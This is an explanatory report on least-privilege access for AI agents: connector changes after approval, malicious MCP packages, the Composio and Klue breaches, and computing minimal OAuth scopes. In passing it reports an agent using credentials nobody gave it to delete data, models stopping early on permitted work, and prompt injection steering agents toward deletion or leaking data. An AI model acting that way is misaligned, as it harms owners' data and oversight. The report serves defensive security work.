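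### Whether better models will solve the problem

The low rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the best evidence that better models will make narrow permissions less important, and newer models may do better still. But part of Claude's result came from stopping early. Without guidance, it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios, and in most of the others it tried each limited tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Stopping keeps the data safe, but owners who want the work done will probably ask for more persistence.

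PocketOS was also using what Crane describes as Anthropic's flagship model, from the same generation as the Claude model that did so well in the tests. One incident can't show how often such a model makes this mistake, but it does show a kind of mistake that ToolPrivBench doesn't cover. The benchmark gives agents their tools and doesn't test whether they will search for credentials nobody gave them, which a more capable model may be better at finding.

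Some judgements also depend on what the owner wants. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) asked six leading models to choose among permission grants that were each sufficient for a task. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a grant that contained no smaller sufficient grant. They picked one that was smallest on all four of Xu's measures of risk only 66.7% of the time, though often no grant was smallest on all four. For example, to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use a permission covering 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission covering 565 operations across many more services. The better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about data being altered or exposed, which a model cannot work out from the task.

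Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks a week and one task in 1,000 ends in a destructive mistake, or about one mistake a week. A better model that makes such a mistake only once in 100,000 tasks would make one roughly every two years. That rate is good enough if someone can undo the mistake in an hour, and tight permissions may not be worth the trouble. But it is too high if the mistake could delete the only copy of a customer database, particularly as prompt injection can lead an otherwise careful agent to the same deletion.

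## Connectors that change after they are approved

A connector that had only the access it needed when a company approved it can do much more a month later. The vendor may have added tools, rewritten the descriptions that guide the model or requested more scopes, often just to offer new features. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors in the two products from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931 of them, or 37%.

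### What PromptArmor counted

| Change | Number |
|---|---:|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed what inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began sending general instructions to the model | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the address they communicate through | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to write | 21 |
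| Tools relabelled from read-only to able to write | 12 |
| Connectors that gained new interfaces | 8 |

Many of these changes are probably harmless. A new description may correct a mistake, and a new label may correctly mark a tool that could always write. The 21 read-only connectors that gained write tools matter more, because a company may have reviewed them lightly, believing they could not change anything. They make up less than 1% of the connectors tracked, or roughly 2% of those without a write tool.

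The 283 connectors began sending instructions partly because OpenAI had just added a field for such instructions to ChatGPT. Most vendors use the field to help the model work with their tools, but the text can also affect what the model does elsewhere in the conversation. The connector from the software vendor Aleph instructs the agent to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with.

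PromptArmor sells monitoring of connector changes, and its headline figure of one change every nine minutes is less useful than its counts. That rate would mean about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the categories in the table add up to fewer than 4,000. The figure also covers every connector in both products, and no company uses them all. If a company had 40 connectors that changed at the measured rate, about 15 would change in six weeks.

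The 37% figure may understate the share of connectors that change over a full six weeks. The two products together listed about 1,440 connectors in early May and 2,470 at the end of June, so PromptArmor must have observed many of its 2,517 connectors for only part of the period.

Datadog, Zscaler and Monday.com had the most changes, and GitHub and Slack were also in the top ten. Established vendors have large teams releasing new features, so a vendor's good reputation doesn't mean its connector will stay the same.

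### Dropbox and Slack

Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write rose from 3 to 10, and the number marked destructive (able to delete or overwrite something) rose from 0 to 4. An employee who connected Dropbox in May to search for contracts could have had an assistant with deletion tools by the end of June.

The connector also went from 0 permission scopes to 8. Three of its tools could already write when the count was 0, so it had access then and probably had not declared its scopes. The increase may therefore reflect better disclosure as well as wider access.

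Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, including new ones that create channels, invite people, and edit or delete messages. Its scopes rose from 1 to 34. Part of this rise may also come from a change in which scopes the connector declared, because Slack's scopes are narrow and one seems too few for 14 tools. Dropbox and Slack appear to account for 41 of the 86 new scopes, so that total is a poor measure of how much access grew.

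The new tools are easier to interpret. A company that uses Slack's connector only to search old discussions gains nothing from a tool that invites people, and an agent that misreads a request could use it to add the wrong person to a private channel.

### Whether anyone has to consent again

PromptArmor says that changes to connectors rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent, but it gives no count. Under OAuth, whether a change requires new consent depends mainly on whether the existing token already permits the new action.

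Suppose the vendor of the sales manager's scheduling assistant adds a tool for sending mail. If her token lacks the sending scope, the mail service rejects the request until she goes through the consent screen again. But if the vendor requested that scope at the start, the new tool works immediately and she sees no consent screen. She also sees none when the vendor rewrites a tool's description or changes its inputs, because OAuth consent applies to scopes rather than to individual tools. A vendor that requests broad scopes early can therefore keep adding features without asking again.

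Write permission often includes deletion, so a user who let a connector save files may already have given it enough access to delete them. If the vendor's server uses an API key or service account with wide access, a new tool may need no consent from the user.

The AI products' own checks only partly fill this gap. OpenAI automatically checks changed tool definitions, but the customer does not get to decide whether to accept the changes. Claude prompts the user before a destructive action, so the user can refuse a newly added deletion, but only if the vendor has labelled the tool as destructive.

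Cursor is stricter about the MCP settings stored with a project. According to BeyondMachines, version 1.3, released in July 2025, asks for approval after any change to them, even an added space. Through version 1.2.4, Cursor kept trusting approved settings after someone changed them, so an attacker who could edit a shared project could make a harmful command run whenever a colleague opened it. The new check catches a changed command, but a remote server can still add tools without any change to those settings.

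### How quickly registry entries go out of date

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) examines change in the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. To list a server, its author must prove control of a GitHub repository or web domain, but Errico and colleagues note that the registry requires no code review. Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers, and computed separate hashes of each entry and its description. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes whenever the text does.

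Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. Three-quarters of the servers observed over at least ten intervals never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

These rates are much lower than PromptArmor's, but PromptArmor tracked the tools that servers offered, which Bharti did not observe. A registry description is a summary of at most 100 characters, and a server could have doubled its tools without appearing in Bharti's results.

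Bharti also shows why frequent changes need not mean that most servers change. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If each change had affected a different server, the share changed after 30 days would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The measured share was only a third of that, because the same servers kept changing.

PromptArmor suggests using how much a connector has changed in the past to judge how likely it is to change again. Bharti tested this on the registry and found that servers whose descriptions changed in the first half of the study were 4.8 times as likely as others to change them in the second half. But few servers had changed before, so rechecking the 5% with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. About half of all description changes came from servers that had joined too recently to be ranked.

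Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and also checking the whole registry regularly. Checking the registry weekly would take about 2,700 reviews a day. A company with 40 connectors can check all of them every week, so it doesn't need to guess which will change.

The study also examined Bharti's own scanner, which uses a language model to judge descriptions. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 applied to text that the registry no longer published. In 379 of those cases (51% of them, and about 2% of all verdicts), the text was already out of date when the scanner judged it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. Bharti treats the finding as secondary, and others cannot check it because the scanner's records are unpublished.

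A human reviewer could easily make the same mistake by relying on a vendor's documentation or a saved list of tools. Bharti's scanner no longer assesses a copy more than 24 hours old. A company can similarly fetch the list from the live server on the day of the review.

### postmark-mcp, 2025

A maker can also publish a harmless server, wait for people to install it, and then make it malicious. Errico and colleagues call this a "rugpull".

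Postmark is a service that developers use to send email from their software. In 2025, a developer copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server and published it under the name postmark-mcp on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. Koi reports that the first 15 versions worked properly, but that version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent the developer a hidden copy of every email that went through the server. Koi is a company that sells products for detecting such changes.

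Koi describes the case as a betrayal of trust built up over time, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* suggests a much shorter history. It dates the package to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to two days later.

The damage is also uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were using the package, assuming that 20% of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads. Neither figure shows how many companies sent real mail through the package.

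Narrower permissions would have done little, because the server needed permission to send mail, and that was enough to let it add a hidden recipient to any message. Checking who published the package would have been more useful, because Postmark had not published it. The developer deleted it from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept working.

### The tampered Claude Code extension, 2026

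On 29 October 2026, an attacker put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The extension lets developers use Anthropic's coding agent inside their editor. Checking the publisher would not have helped Cursor's users. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, Anthropic did not develop the malicious version, which affected at most 5,000 users.

The attacker used a credential stolen from Cursor, the last in a chain of thefts that began at Cursor's supplier Fireworks AI. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* acknowledges that the incident involved "credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the attacker placed the copies directly in the cache that supplies the marketplace's downloads. The copies carried the identifier of Anthropic's real extension.

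The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the code tried to give the attacker lasting login access to the developer's machine and reported the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like passwords or cloud keys. Enabling remote login required administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Windows and Mac machines, so the attacker probably could not log in to many of them.

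Uninstalling the extension did not undo what it had already done. Cursor advised affected users to isolate the machine, consider rebuilding it and replace every credential accessible from it. Cursor first named one malicious version and later added a second, so a company that searched only for the first could have missed infected machines.

Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that agents and automatic updates increasingly install such software without a person involved. He recommends watching what software does after installation, since a coding extension normally has no reason to add login keys to a machine. Such monitoring might have caught the attack quickly, but only after the code had started running.

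### Remedies and their costs

The table shows what four remedies would probably have done in three of these cases.

| Remedy | New tools in Dropbox's connector | postmark-mcp | Tampered Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a version | No effect, because the vendor runs the server | Prevents it if fixed at an earlier version | Prevents it if fixed at an earlier, genuine copy |
| Hashing tool definitions | Detects them | Misses it, because only the code changed | Misses it, because the attack was in the extension's own code |
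| Blocking new tools | Prevents their use | No effect | No effect |
| Attestation of a remote server | Shows whether an approved version is running | No effect on software on the user's machine | No effect on software on the user's machine |

A company hashes tool definitions by recording a fingerprint of each tool's name, description, inputs and labels when it approves a connector. Software then checks the server's current definitions against these fingerprints at each connection or on a schedule. The company has to keep this record itself because the MCP registry has rules for numbering versions of a server but not of the tools inside it (API Evangelist, 2026).

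Hashes take almost no time to compute, but reviewers need time to read the changes, most of which will be harmless. Formatting can also cause false alarms. In Bharti's study, 34 of 781 apparent mismatches came only from extra spaces at the start or end of the text. Reviewers should see the old and new text side by side, because they can't judge a change from a warning that something changed.

Blocking new tools until someone approves them goes further. A gateway, a program between the assistant and its servers, can pass along only the tools on an approved list. Slack's 18 additional tools would have stayed unavailable until someone asked for them. This would barely affect employees who only search Slack, but those who want to create channels would have to wait. A company could save time by letting new read-only tools through automatically, but such a tool may bring private data or hostile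 text into a session that can also post elsewhere. An administrator should check whether an AI product switches new tools on by default before relying on the product's tool settings.

Pinning a version means installing one particular release and refusing updates until someone reviews them. It works only for software that the company installs itself. The company should also record a hash of the approved file, because whoever controls the store can put different files behind the same version number. For a new release, the company needs a hash or signature from the maker that it can check without relying on the store.

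Pinning also delays security patches. For example, a company that stayed on an old version of the official MCP library for Python would have kept a flaw that could expose login credentials. Vaughan's *MCP Registry Description Drift* recommends pinning but notes that a pinned version becomes outdated if nobody updates it. This is a serious drawback, because most updates are legitimate and some fix flaws that attackers already know about.

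A reasonable compromise is to delay ordinary updates for a few days and install urgent security fixes after a quick check. With even a one-day delay, users would probably have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension, which was available for about 11 hours. However, waiting helps only if someone else finds the problem before the delay ends, and an attacker may describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

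None of these methods shows what code a vendor is running on a remote server. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes attestation, in which the system running the server supplies signed evidence of the software on it. A separate verifier checks that evidence against the versions the vendor's policy accepts. If they match, the assistant gets a short-lived permit for a particular action, such as updating one support ticket. A gate on the vendor's side checks the permit just before the tool runs, because someone could replace the software after the assistant first connects.

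The researchers tested four kinds of legitimate task and six kinds of attack, ten times each under five designs. The full system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. The time within which 95% of requests finished was 25.7% longer than with OAuth alone. These tests ran locally and mostly used simulated evidence, so the delay in a working product could be quite different.

Attestation also does not show that the approved software is safe. If a vendor approves a release that secretly copies mail, the evidence will correctly show that the approved release is running. Vendors would have to install the gate and update their list of accepted versions with every release. Customers cannot do this for them, but they can control what the token permits. If it only permits reading one calendar, a changed server could still leak that calendar, but could not use the token to open the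 mailbox or delete an event.

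## Composio and Klue, 2026: internal tools and forgotten credentials

A company's own tools can have wider access than any vendor's connector, and they can escape review for the same reason Context.ai's free product did at Vercel. In May and June 2026, attackers exploited such access at two software suppliers, Composio and Klue, and stole tokens for their customers' accounts. The Composio attacker went through an internal monitoring tool, and the Klue attacker used a credential that seems to date from a 2022 pilot project.

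### From a monitoring tool to customers' tokens

Composio lets developers connect AI agents to services such as GitHub, Gmail and Slack. The developers' users approve each connection, and Composio stores the tokens. As in the Vercel breach a month earlier, the victims lost control of their accounts through an AI supplier that many of them may never have heard of.

According to Composio (2026), the attacker tried many combinations of exploits before getting into an internal agentic tool that monitored the company's infrastructure and reported connector failures. The attacker used this tool to get elevated access to the automated systems that repair connectors. They then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox (an isolated environment) where Composio runs tools, gained further privileges step by step, and ran their own code there. Composio describes the attacker as highly skilled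 and probably assisted by advanced AI. Its bulletin contains little evidence for this beyond the attacker's speed and knowledge of the system, and a company that has just lost customers' tokens has some reason to say it.

Composio lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and 41 others, including 12 for Gmail. Nearly half of the 41 were Composio's own test accounts. The company puts the total at about 0.3% of active connections, which implies roughly 1.7 million active connections. The small percentage is not very reassuring, because one GitHub token can open many private repositories. One leaked token gave access to Composio's own production code, which the company then obfuscated to make further weaknesses harder for the attacker to find.

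The attacker probably also had access to a cache of 5,241 Composio API keys, which customers' programs use to call Composio. Composio did not know whether the attacker had copied any. This uncertainty may matter more than the 0.3%, because a stolen key might have exposed connections that are not on the list. Composio's interface could apparently return a user's access token to a caller if the customer had turned off a masking setting. The company disabled this after the breach.

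Composio did not say what data the attacker had read with the stolen tokens, and the investigation was still under way when it posted its last update on 27 May. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* reports that Composio first indicated that the incident had not affected Hatz, but late on 23 May advised all users to replace their API keys and reset every connected account. Hatz disabled its Composio integrations.

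Outside accounts describe a different beginning. According to Kapoor's *The Composio Breach* (2026), the attacker got in by using one employee's Gmail token to read the employee's mail and open a "magic link" (a one-time login link sent by email), which signed the attacker in to the monitoring tool. Kapoor works for Material Security, which sells monitoring of OAuth grants.

The bulletin says the attacker used stolen Gmail tokens, belonging to "certain" employees, with magic links to enter auxiliary systems. It does not say whether this happened before or after the attacker entered the monitoring tool. Its description of an attacker trying one exploit after another fits a flaw in the tool slightly better than a login with a stolen token. Kapoor relies on Composio's disclosure, so his version adds an interpretation but no new evidence. He also writes that the attacker took the 5,241 API keys,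 which goes further than the bulletin.

Composio should first have tightened control over what its employees had connected to their mail if the attacker started with the Gmail tokens, or protected the tool better if the attacker started there. Either way, the attacker got from the tool to the repair systems because the tool had access to them.

### Separating monitoring from repair

The bulletin does not explain why a tool for reporting failures could reach the systems that fix them. Speed is a plausible reason. A company with more than a million connections would rather let software fix a connector that breaks at night than wake an engineer, and the easiest way to automate the repair is to let the monitor start it.

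Reporting a failing connector requires permission to read error counts and logs, while repairing it may require permission to change its settings, restart a service or replace a tool definition. An attacker who takes over a read-only program may learn a good deal about the system, but cannot use that program's credential to change anything.

Composio could have given the two programs separate credentials and let them communicate only through a queue. The monitor would write short reports in a fixed form, such as a connector's name and an error code. The repair program would check the fault itself and choose from a fixed list of repairs. That list would not include registering a new tool definition, which would require an engineer. An attacker who controlled the monitor could then have filed false reports and caused needless restarts, but could not have used the monitor to register malicious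 tools.

This design would not stop every attack. If the repair program is an agent that reads error messages as free text, an attacker could put a prompt injection in those messages to misuse its wider access. Logs sometimes contain tokens, so a read-only monitor can leak them. An attacker with employees' Gmail tokens might also have signed in to the repair systems directly, if those systems accepted magic links. Requiring an engineer to approve new tool definitions would still have helped, as long as nobody could approve them from a stolen mailbox.

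The drawback would be slower repairs for unusual faults. Composio did not state in its bulletin how often its systems needed to register new tools automatically, so the size of this drawback is hard to judge.

### Klue: a credential from an old pilot

Klue sells software that helps salespeople gather information about competitors. Its Battlecards product connects to customers' Salesforce systems, and Klue stores the OAuth tokens for these connections. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a GitHub personal access token on 11 June 2026 to add code to the service that runs Klue's integrations. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens, much as attackers had collected tokens from Drift the year before.

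Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and told Klue on 12 June. Klue disabled the GitHub token and replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning. On 17 June, Salesforce announced that it had blocked the Battlecards connection. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) attributes the incident to Klue's app and says the Salesforce platform had no vulnerability.

Klue reacted much faster than Salesloft had in the Drift case, but the attacker still had one day, which was enough time to take customers' data. The security firm ReliaQuest found almost 1,000 queries in 15 minutes at one customer, according to NHIMG (2026), which sells training in managing software credentials. At Huntress, a security company, the attacker took business contacts, price quotes and sales notes from Salesforce. The attacker also used Klue's connection to Gong, another sales product, to read information about Huntress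 employees.

Klue has not published the number of customers affected. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), written for US brokerage firms, says more than a dozen organizations had confirmed that they were affected. An extortion group claimed 195, but it had a financial reason to exaggerate.

Several sources give partial accounts of the GitHub token's history. Huntress (2026) writes that the attacker seems to have used "a long-disused but still active credential", which Klue had created to prototype an integration it later abandoned. In a public statement quoted by Nudge Security (2026), Klue called it a "compromised legacy credential". According to NHIMG, a Klue spokesperson told TechCrunch that Klue had given the credential to a third party in 2022 for a limited pilot.

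Klue's later summary of the CrowdStrike investigation mentions the GitHub token but not the pilot. NHIMG treats the token and the pilot credential as the same, which is probably right because each account describes the credential that let the attacker into the integration service, although FINRA calls it a service-account credential. CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker got the token, so it may have leaked from Klue, the pilot partner or somewhere else.

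If these accounts are correct, the token had two faults. Klue left it active for about four years, and it could change production code, which is broad access for a limited pilot. Correcting either fault would probably have stopped this attack. Even if Klue had forgotten the token, an attacker could not have used it to insert the code that collected customers' tokens if it could only read one repository. They might still have found useful secrets in that repository.

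Klue has since blocked all personal access tokens in its GitHub organization and moved its workflows to other methods, including short-lived credentials that expire automatically. A token issued in 2022 with a 90-day limit would have expired by the spring of 2023, more than three years before the attack, even if no one remembered the pilot.

Forgotten integrations are not always harmful. Huntress had connected Stripe, a payments service, to Salesforce but never used the integration. One of the stolen Huntress files was for Stripe, but it contained only dates and similar details because the integration had never collected payment data.

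### How an internal tool collects access

Klue's token appears to have stayed active after a prototype ended. Composio has not explained how its monitoring tool got its access, which may have been deliberate. In many companies, though, tools become over-scoped without anyone intending it, through a series of small decisions that each seem sensible at the time.

Suppose an engineer at an online furniture shop spends two days building the first version of an internal tool for support staff, a page that shows a customer's order beside their complaint. The page only needs to read the orders table. A service account would take a week to arrange, so she uses her own database login, which can read, change and delete every table. She intends to replace the login if the page proves useful.

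The support staff find the page useful and ask for more features. She adds a refund button and pastes in an API key that permits every operation on the shop's payment account. She then lets the tool send mail from the support mailbox. The sample code she copies also requests permission to read mail, and she accepts both scopes.

A year later, the finance team moves refunds to another system. A developer deletes the refund button and the code behind it. The payment key stays in the tool's settings. Removing a feature does not revoke the credential it used, and the developer isn't sure whether a monthly report still needs the key.

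When the engineer leaves, the IT department disables her login, which breaks the support page. Within an hour, someone turns the login back on and relabels it as a service account. It keeps all her permissions, and no one at the company knows why it has them.

Finally, the support team wants an agent to draft replies. A developer puts an MCP server in front of the tool, using the same settings. He gives the server a single tool that runs any database query, so he won't have to write one for each kind of question. The agent needs to read orders and delivery addresses, but it can now also delete them.

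| Stage | What the tool needs | What its credentials permit |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Read orders | Read, change and delete every table in the database |
| New features | Read orders and addresses, issue refunds, send mail | The same, plus every operation on the payment account, and reading and sending mail in the support mailbox |
| Refunds removed | Read orders and addresses, send mail | Unchanged |
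| Engineer leaves | Read orders and addresses, send mail | Unchanged, with no owner |
| Agent connected | Read orders and addresses, send approved replies | Unchanged. The agent can use the whole database, and also the payment account and mailbox if it can read the settings file |

All the excess access dates from the first two stages. Connecting the agent made misuse more likely but added no permissions, so a reviewer who asks only what new access the agent needs would find nothing to object to.

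The developer could have avoided most of this at the last stage by giving the MCP server a new login that could read only two tables. That would have protected the database from the agent, but a thief could still have found the old login and the payment key.

Former employees' accounts also cause security problems in practice. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that someone used a GitHub token to copy about 170 private repositories from a former CrowdSec employee's account. CrowdSec linked the token to an earlier attack in which criminals altered TanStack's software packages to steal developers' credentials.

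### How much access goes unused

Several measurements suggest that excess access is normal, although most are published with little explanation of their methods. Parkinson and colleagues cite two in their paper on elastic least privilege, without describing how either was done. One found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that GitHub runs on a project's code, were over-privileged. The other, a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, found that identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of their permissions. Both are older than the paper, which appeared in October 2026, and default settings may have changed since.

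The workflow figure covers a large sample, so it is good evidence that excess permissions were common when the researchers collected the data. It is weaker evidence of danger, because a workflow counts as over-privileged whether it has one unnecessary permission or could rewrite an entire project that it only needs to read.

The 1% figure is even harder to interpret. Cloud providers divide access into thousands of small permissions, and an account with a general read-only role may hold hundreds that it never uses, most of which might do little harm. The result also depends on how long the vendor monitored the accounts. An account may use its permission to restore backups only once in five years, after a disaster, so almost any study would count that permission as unused. An administrator who cut every account to the permissions it had used in the past three months would sometimes remove one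 the company badly needed later.

Parkinson and colleagues consider an agent that works through GitHub's MCP server. Its classic token has the "repo" scope, which covers any repository open to the user. The agent has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools, or about 5% of those available. If the user has access to 50 repositories, the task involves 2% of them.

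The figures on AI agents come from Token Security, a security vendor. In *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, an undated Help Net Security interview, its chief executive Itamar Apelblat discusses the company's finding that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still held live credentials. The interview gives no sample size, selection method or chatbot ages, so the figure may include chatbots created the day before the count as well as ones abandoned a year earlier.

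Even a much lower figure would justify action. If a chatbot has been unused for months, its owner can revoke its credentials with little risk of interrupting anyone's work. Apelblat points out that a chatbot's access is easy to miss because people see a helpful assistant, not the connections configured behind it. Business users often create these chatbots themselves, so the security team may have no record of them.

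Token Security also found that 51% of the chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. A hard-coded credential is a secret, such as an API key, written directly into a program's code or settings. Anyone who can read the settings can copy it. The percentage counts actions rather than chatbots, so a few chatbots with many actions could account for much of it.

Apelblat says people hard-code keys because it is the quickest way to make a demonstration work, and because many of those building chatbots understand passwords and API keys but not OAuth. He recommends that companies provide approved integrations that use OAuth by default. This seems more promising than telling people not to paste in keys, because it gives someone with a demonstration tomorrow a quick alternative. His company would benefit from wider concern about the problem.

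### Why nobody removes access

If someone removes a permission that a tool still needs, they will usually hear about it the same day. People may never notice an unnecessary permission, because it causes no errors or complaints that would prompt them to look for it. Parkinson and colleagues note that excess authority persists because its holders mostly never exercise it.

Composio's response shows how disruptive removal can be. On 23 May it began deleting every customer API key created before the previous night, after warning customers that production systems still using old keys would break. It also restricted the remaining keys to internet addresses that each customer had used recently, which blocked legitimate requests from people whose address had changed. These steps were reasonable during a serious breach, but a manager would have found the same disruption much harder to justify a month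 earlier, when a breach was only a possibility.

Suppose an administrator at the furniture shop considers revoking the old payment key. She thinks there is a 5% chance that something still depends on it, and that an outage would cost $10,000. If she leaves it active, there is a 0.2% chance each year that someone will misuse it, at a cost of $500,000.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---:|
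| Revoke the key | 5% × $10,000 | $500, once |
| Leave it active | 0.2% × $500,000 | $1,000 every year |

The shop should revoke the key, since the risk of leaving it would exceed the risk of an outage within six months. But if the monthly report fails, everyone will know that the administrator caused it. If she does nothing, there is a 99.8% chance that nobody misuses the key that year, and even after a theft, people would probably blame the thief or the engineer who pasted in the key and left. She can reasonably conclude that leaving the key alone is safer for her.

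She could reduce the chance of an outage by checking when anyone last used the key. If the payment company's log shows no use for 13 months, that period includes every monthly and yearly report, and the 5% might fall to 1%. Many internal tools keep no such log. When several programs share one credential, an administrator may also be unable to tell which one made a request.

Companies that wait until an attack to remove access have more credentials to check and little time to check them, so they make mistakes. Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that Grafana Labs, a software company, replaced a large number of GitHub workflow tokens after detecting malicious activity on 11 May. Its staff missed one token, and the attackers used it to enter the company's repositories and steal its code. A later review found that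 the attack had compromised a workflow that the company had considered safe.

Expiry dates change the administrator's incentive, because access ends unless someone asks to keep it. Parkinson and colleagues propose going further by having AI agents start each task with a small set of permissions and borrow more for a limited time. An agent would see its budget shrink while it held extra permissions, and could hand them back early. The researchers have not tested the idea in practice, and they acknowledge that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, so the system that issues credentials would have to enforce the limits.

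Expiry also causes outages when a tool still needs its access and nobody renews it. At the furniture shop, the support page might stop working on a Saturday because the reminder went to an engineer who had left. The shop can prevent some of these outages by sending reminders to a team instead of one person. If the page stops anyway, the shop at least learns that the page needs a new owner.

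## Working out the smallest set of permissions for a task

Companies find it hard to take access away from a working tool, so it helps to grant little at the start. A reviewer can usually work out the minimum from the service's published documentation. An assistant acts on a mailbox or calendar by calling API methods, which are operations the service offers to other programs, such as "list messages" or "insert event". For each method, the documentation lists the scopes that permit it, and any one of them is enough. The reviewer lists the methods the task needs, then looks for scopes that permit all of them and as little else as possible.

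### The problem in symbols

Let T be the set of methods the task needs, and let M(s) be the set of methods that scope s permits. A grant F is a set of scopes, which together permit:

A(F) = the union of M(s) over every scope s in F

The grant is sufficient if it permits every method the task needs (T ⊆ A(F)). Its excess is A(F) \ T, the methods it permits that the task does not need. The aim is to find a sufficient grant with the smallest excess.

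Each method m in T has a set S(m) of scopes that permit it. A sufficient grant must include at least one scope from S(m) for every method m in T. In mathematics, such a grant is called a hitting set of the sets S(m). The classic hitting-set problem is to find the hitting set with the fewest members. Here, the choice must depend on what each scope permits, because minimizing the number of scopes would favor a single scope for full access to a mailbox over two narrow ones.

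No known method solves every large hitting-set problem quickly, but real scope lists are short. Gmail has 14 scopes, so a computer can check all 16,384 possible combinations almost instantly.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately can permit more than the task needs. Suppose a task uses two methods, one that accepts scope X or Z and another that accepts Y or Z. X and Y permit ten methods each, with none in common, and Z permits twelve. Someone who considers the methods one at a time will choose X and Y, which together permit twenty methods, although Z alone would be enough for the task.

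### An assistant that reads unread mail and adds events

Suppose an assistant reads a user's unread mail and adds any appointments it finds to the user's Google calendar. According to Google's *Method: users.messages.list*, listing messages returns only their identifiers, so the assistant needs a second method to get the text of each message. It needs a third to insert events.

The table shows the main candidates from the scope lists that Google publishes for Gmail and Calendar.

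| Scope | Enough for the task? | What it permits beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gmail access | Yes | Sending mail and permanently deleting all of it |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Writing and sending mail, and moving it to the trash |
| gmail.readonly | Yes | Reading all other mail, and the account's mail settings |
| gmail.metadata | No, because it excludes the text of messages | Reading the headers and labels of all other mail |
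| calendar | Yes | Sharing and permanently deleting every calendar the user can access |
| calendar.events | Yes | Viewing and editing events on all the user's calendars |
| calendar.events.owned | Yes, on calendars the user owns | Viewing, changing and deleting events on those calendars |
| calendar.app.created | Only if the events can go in a separate calendar | Changing and deleting events in calendars the assistant created |

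The best choice is gmail.readonly with calendar.events.owned. A user who doesn't mind having a second calendar could replace calendar.events.owned with calendar.app.created, which would prevent the assistant from accessing existing events.

Published lists of the scopes an API call accepts can mislead a reviewer who relies on them alone. A developer's note, *GmailのAPIでのエラー*, reports that Google listed gmail.metadata among the scopes for getting a message, but that the API would not return the full message under that scope. A reviewer should test the chosen permissions before approving them.

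Even the best choice of scopes grants much more access than the task needs. No Gmail scope covers only unread mail, because "unread" is a filter that the assistant adds to its request. Permission to create events also allows deleting them, so an assistant that makes a mistake could clear the user's calendar.

A small extra feature can also require a much broader scope. With gmail.readonly, the assistant can't mark a message as read, so it has to keep its own record of the messages it has handled. A developer who wants to mark them as read in Gmail instead needs gmail.modify, which also permits sending mail. A reviewer who sees gmail.modify in a request should ask which feature needs it.

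Customers often cannot choose the scopes because the vendor has already set them. Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards* lists the full calendar scope as required to create an event, although Google offers narrower ones. A customer who has worked out the smallest set of scopes for the task can ask the vendor to support it, or choose another connector.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) automates this calculation for AI agents. It reads each service's documentation and arranges the service's scopes in a hierarchy, with scope A below scope B if B permits every method that A does. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods have more than one route through the hierarchy, so the method-by-method shortcut is unreliable there.

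The agent submits a plan of the methods it intends to call, and MiniScope solves an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Here xₛ is 1 if the grant includes scope s and 0 if it does not:

minimize the sum of cost(s) · xₛ over all scopes s

subject to: for every method m in T, the sum of xₛ over the scopes in S(m) ≥ 1

MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it permits. If the user has already granted some scopes, MiniScope fixes their variables at 1 and looks for the additional scopes with the lowest total weight.

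This cost function is easy to compute but crude. It counts a method twice if two chosen scopes permit it, so MiniScope can miss the grant with the smallest actual excess. It also doesn't account for whose data a method can reach. In Zhu and colleagues' hierarchy, calendar.events.owned sits above calendar.events because it permits more methods, even though it covers fewer calendars. For the mail and calendar assistant, MiniScope would therefore probably choose calendar.events, which lets the assistant edit events on calendars that colleagues have shared with the user. The researchers designed MiniScope so that others can substitute a different cost function.

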